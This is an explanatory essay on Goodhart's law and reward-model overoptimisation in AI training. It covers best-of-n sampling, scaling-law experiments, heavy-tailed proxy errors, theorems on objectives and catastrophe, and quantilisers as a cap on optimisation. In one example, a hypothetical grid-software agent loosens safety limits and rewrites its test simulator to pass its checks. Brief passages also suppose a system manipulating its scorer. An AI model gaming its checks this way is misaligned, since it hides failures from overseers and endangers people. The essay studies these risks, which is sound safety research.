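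The worry is older than modern AI. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth lists everyday proxies, such as test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. A school can raise its test scores by teaching better or by drilling pupils in exam technique, and drilling becomes more tempting as more depends on the scores.

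### How selection magnifies small errors

Scott Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* that optimisation can turn very small probabilities and errors into large ones. Suppose we draw a million numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A number picked at random has about a 0.003 per cent chance of being above 4, but the largest of the million is almost certainly above 4. If a number above 4 stands for a rare flaw that happens to raise the score, a strong search will nearly always find the flaw, while a weak one hardly ever will.

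Garrabrant's other example changes the target slightly. We draw random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep whichever is farthest from 0.499. We keep the largest number 51 per cent of the time with ten draws, 93 per cent with 1,000, and practically always with a million. If we move the target to 0.501, these percentages apply to the smallest number instead. An error of 0.002 in the target hardly matters with ten draws, but with a million it almost always moves the result from one end of the range to the other.

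Neither example shows that strong selection makes things worse on average, and with ordinary noise, like the errors in the chemist's measurements, it doesn't. Suppose an editor picks the essay with the highest mark. The true quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 10 points, the marker's errors have one of 5, and both follow bell curves. If the errors have nothing to do with quality, the real part of an essay's lead over the average is, in expectation,

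real lead = lead in marks × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the real fraction of the winner's lead is 100/125, or 80 per cent. The best of 16 essays leads by 19.7 marks on average, of which 15.8 are real and 3.9 are luck. The best of 1,000 leads by 36.2, of which 29.0 are real and 7.2 are luck. With 1,000 essays, the editor overestimates the winner by more but also gets a much better essay.

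The argument therefore depends on a worse kind of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss several, using the length of an AI model's answers as an example. Longer answers may be better within the range the scorer learned from but worse beyond it. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer raises its score without improving it. A capable enough system might deliberately manipulate the scorer.

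### Measuring the pressure in best-of-n sampling

To test the argument, researchers need to vary the strength of optimisation. The simplest way is **best-of-n sampling**, in which a language model writes n answers and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. KL divergence measures how far this selection moves the output from what the model would have written by itself.

We can calculate the divergence by giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's answers that score no higher. The rank of a single random answer is spread evenly over that range. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has a probability of uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the slope of uⁿ. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier. For the selected answers, ln u averages −1/n, so

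KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, perfect selection moves the output by only 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long text.

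Yudkowsky's optimisation power gives a larger number for the same selection. An answer at rank u has a default probability of 1 − u of being matched or beaten, so it scores log₂(1/(1 − u)) bits. To find the average, we can compare ln(1/(1 − u)) for a random answer to the life of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment and lasts one year on average. The best of n answers corresponds to the longest-lasting of n bulbs. With n bulbs burning, the first failure takes 1/n of a year on average, the next takes 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full year. The expected score is therefore

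(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ ln 2 bits

For n = 16 the sum is 3.38, which gives 4.88 bits. A single unselected answer already scores 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (upper bound) | Expected optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.52 bits | 10.80 bits |
| 60,000 | 14.43 bits | 16.71 bits |

Most of the 2.23-bit gap at n = 16 is the 1.44 bits of optimisation power that a single random answer scores on average, without any selection. Subtracting these leaves 3.43 bits, still more than the KL divergence of 2.65, because the two measures treat extreme results differently. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so no answer contributes more than log₂16 = 4 bits to the average behind the KL figure. Optimisation power has no such limit, so if one of the 16 answers is a one-in-a-million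 success, it scores 20 bits, although selecting it took no more effort than usual. KL divergence is the better measure for experiments on optimisation pressure because it is zero without selection.

### When the true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues studied how the real objective changes as this pressure increases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then optimise a language model for the reward model's score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used these as proxies.

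As they optimised harder against a proxy, the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was

true reward = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, using up the whole gain takes four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 3 nats, or the best of about 54 answers, the gain would be gone at 12 nats, or the best of about 440,000. The researchers chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

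Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to better results. Increasing the size of the *optimised* model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the true reward peaked or how far the proxy overstated it. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a proxy faster, but it comes from only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

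The experiment also showed a limit of KL divergence as a measure of optimisation strength. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n did, both to reach its peak score and to go past that peak. A model can change a lot in style without affecting any score, while a small, targeted change can affect the score a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. A threshold in nats for "sufficiently optimised" would also have to specify the optimisation method.

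*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in training methods that learn from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A correction to stop models from writing longer answers did not prevent the decline.

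### Errors with heavy tails

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward, hoping to keep the model where the proxy is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not extremely rare.

Suppose one answer in a million has an error that adds 1,000 points to its score. A model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points on average. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08 nats. Now suppose one answer in a trillion has an error that adds a million points. A model that gives such answers once in 100,000 times gains the same 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If even rarer errors continue to add larger amounts in this way,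 a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original, while being no more useful.

The trick doesn't work if the errors follow a bell curve. An error of 1,000 standard deviations then has a probability of roughly e^(−500,000), so producing such an error 1 per cent of the time would take about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. The marker's errors in the essay example were of this harmless kind.

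They then examined two open-source reward models. On text written by a language model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked like a bell curve. On random strings of tokens the evidence was less clear. A search for strings with extremely high scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

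This suggests that the errors of those reward models had light tails. It doesn't show that the errors were independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably weren't. The proof also shows only that the bad policies exist, and training might not produce them. Developers can rule them out by capping the reward.

### How the safe amount depends on the data

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a gap between a system's behaviour and its intended objective is unavoidable. Even if the designers specify the objective perfectly, the network may be unable to represent the best behaviour, the data are finite, and training stops short of the optimum. The paper also argues that without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell harmless ones from those that lead to collapse under strong optimisation. This supports caution, but the editor's essays show that an unavoidable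 gap need not be harmful.

The latest experiments try to work out how far developers can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data give no information about any others, so the best anyone can do is find the best of those 2M.

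The limit grows slowly with data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The useful amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n achieved with each proxy. This reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted. With the smallest proxy, ln M itself fitted the results about equally well, so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

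In their mathematical model, the gain levels off under heavy optimisation pressure but does not fall. The proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and it gives an average score to any answer the data provide no information about. On average, maximising such an estimate can't do worse than picking at random. The decline Gao and colleagues saw therefore depends on proxies that give confident but wrong scores to unfamiliar answers. This suggests training reward models to score such answers more cautiously, as well as limiting optimisation pressure.

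### How much information a safe objective needs

All of these experiments select text, so the worst result is a bad answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective causes a catastrophe. Its theorems cover objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about.

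One definition of catastrophe is based on a comparison of two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen objective. It rearranges the world to suit that objective, and the result is probably terrible for people. The second robot is dangerous because it is competent. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

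Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(V‖B)

V is the threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1. B is the baseline, the true reward from maximising an unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. D(V‖B) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability B. The *attainability* a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

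With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01,

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows where the million comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only 1 per cent are safe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to work for all of them. For the agent to be safe half the time, the proxy must give a safe outcome the top score in half the groups, whereas chance alone would do so in one group in a hundred. This takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with any other.

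The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is about eight times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest data set, but a large company could collect them.

The result becomes alarming only if attainability is much lower. If it is one in a trillion, the minimum is 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes. Lowering the baseline has far less effect. A hundredfold reduction, to 0.0001, raises the original figure only from 2.3 to 5.6 million bits.

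Marklund and colleagues expect very low attainability in practice because an outcome, in their sense, is a whole history of what happens. Their example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it rewrites the simulator. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

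### Whether the assumptions fit real systems

The first theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another that happens a second later. But people specify what they want for many outcomes at once. For example, "keep the power on" covers an enormous number of possible histories.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which divides outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The formula is the same, except that attainability now means the chance of reaching at least one outcome in the cell. They argue that grouping outcomes won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be either all attainable or all unattainable. In that case a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the minimum stays at 2.3 million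 bits.

The conclusion depends heavily on that step. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent has a 63 per cent chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four. Keeping the power on for a year looks more like this case, because a competent agent could nearly always find some way to do it, even though it could hardly ever produce one exact sequence of log entries. With such a low minimum, the theorem no longer shows that a safe objective is impractical, though it doesn't prove that a short objective is safe either, because it gives only a lower bound.

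The theorems also assume that what the agent can achieve carries no information about what the designer wants. This is doubtful in environments that people have built to suit their needs. For example, a safety limit on a sensor suggests that someone wanted it there. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest that agents might learn what people want from the environment.

In their model, the designer also fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world, whereas companies revise their objectives when they see bad behaviour. Revising them helps if the early failures are survivable and someone notices them. An agent that rewrites the simulator makes its failures harder to notice.

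The theorems are about an agent that maximises its proxy perfectly when it acts, and this is its biggest difference from today's models. Developers usually stop training well before the proxy is maximised, then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Such a model has been optimised for a proxy but is not necessarily searching for ways to increase it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether these frozen models are safe. Their results apply more directly to a system that plans explicitly for a score, and would apply to a trained model only if it behaved like such a system.

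### Some pressure is better than none

A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weak optimisation. They start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and shift the odds towards those with higher proxy scores. A parameter λ sets the strength of this shift. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it increasingly picks the policies with the highest proxy scores. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ do better than no optimisation, provided only that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

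Suppose two policies look equally good at first, but one has a true value of 1 and the other 0. The proxy is a tenth of the true value plus a lot of random noise, so it contains little information about the true value. Choosing at random gives an average true value of 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses the better policy slightly more often, and the average rises by about 0.0025. The noise is equally likely to favour either policy, so to a first approximation it cancels out and the small true signal remains.

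This matches the first part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the true reward rises. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist, and the gain may be tiny. A designer can't use it to find the best λ, or to work out how much further the agent can optimise the proxy before the benefit turns into harm.

### Quantilisers as a deliberate cap

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a **quantiliser** ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, picks from the top 10 per cent. The percentage is a share of the probability in a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action.

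The safety guarantee holds because restricting the choice to the top tenth makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. If some actions do harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. For example, if a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser will cause it at most once in 100,000, even if nobody knows what the disaster is.

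Picking from the top fraction q moves the output by exactly log₂(1/q) bits of KL divergence, or 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantiliser. Best-of-10 sampling has the same guarantee, because it also makes each action at most ten times as likely, but its choice is at the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for the quantiliser. Taylor proved that no method gets more expected utility than a quantiliser under the same cap on how much likelier an action can become.

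A limit on KL divergence alone doesn't give this protection. In the heavy-tailed example, the divergence was only 0.00015 nats, yet a one-in-a-trillion answer became ten million times as likely. If that answer were a disaster, the risk would have increased greatly despite the small divergence. A quantiliser prevents this by limiting the probability ratio for every action.

The designer still has to choose q. Suppose expected utility is spread evenly between 0 and 100 under the base distribution, and the average hidden cost is 1. A q-quantiliser then guarantees a net result of at least

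100 − 50q − 1/q

Imitating the base distribution (q = 1) guarantees 49. The best choice is q = 0.14, which guarantees about 86. At q = 0.001 the guarantee falls to about −900, because the agent gains almost no extra utility while the possible hidden harm reaches 1,000. To find the best q, the designer needs at least a rough idea of how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does.

Quantilisation is not always the right method. *when to use quantilization* points out that if hidden losses have a known limit, simply picking the best action may guarantee more. If an action can have either unlimited hidden benefits or unlimited hidden costs, a quantiliser guarantees nothing, because it might choose the beneficial actions less often than a person would. Only exact imitation is then certain to do as well as the base distribution. The essay considers the second case realistic for fully general, autonomous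 work, where actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

The base distribution can also change in response to the rule. A reader of that essay compared quantilising to paying teachers a bonus for passing a threshold instead of for every extra mark. Good teachers who expect to pass would have less reason to teach to the test. A reply pointed out that all the teachers might still exploit the test as far as they can, in which case picking at random from the top scorers gives no protection.

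MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that an agent that picks from the top tenth six times in a row can make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To limit the risk from a long-running agent to a factor of ten, the designer would have to apply the cap once, to whole plans, and would then need a base distribution over plans.
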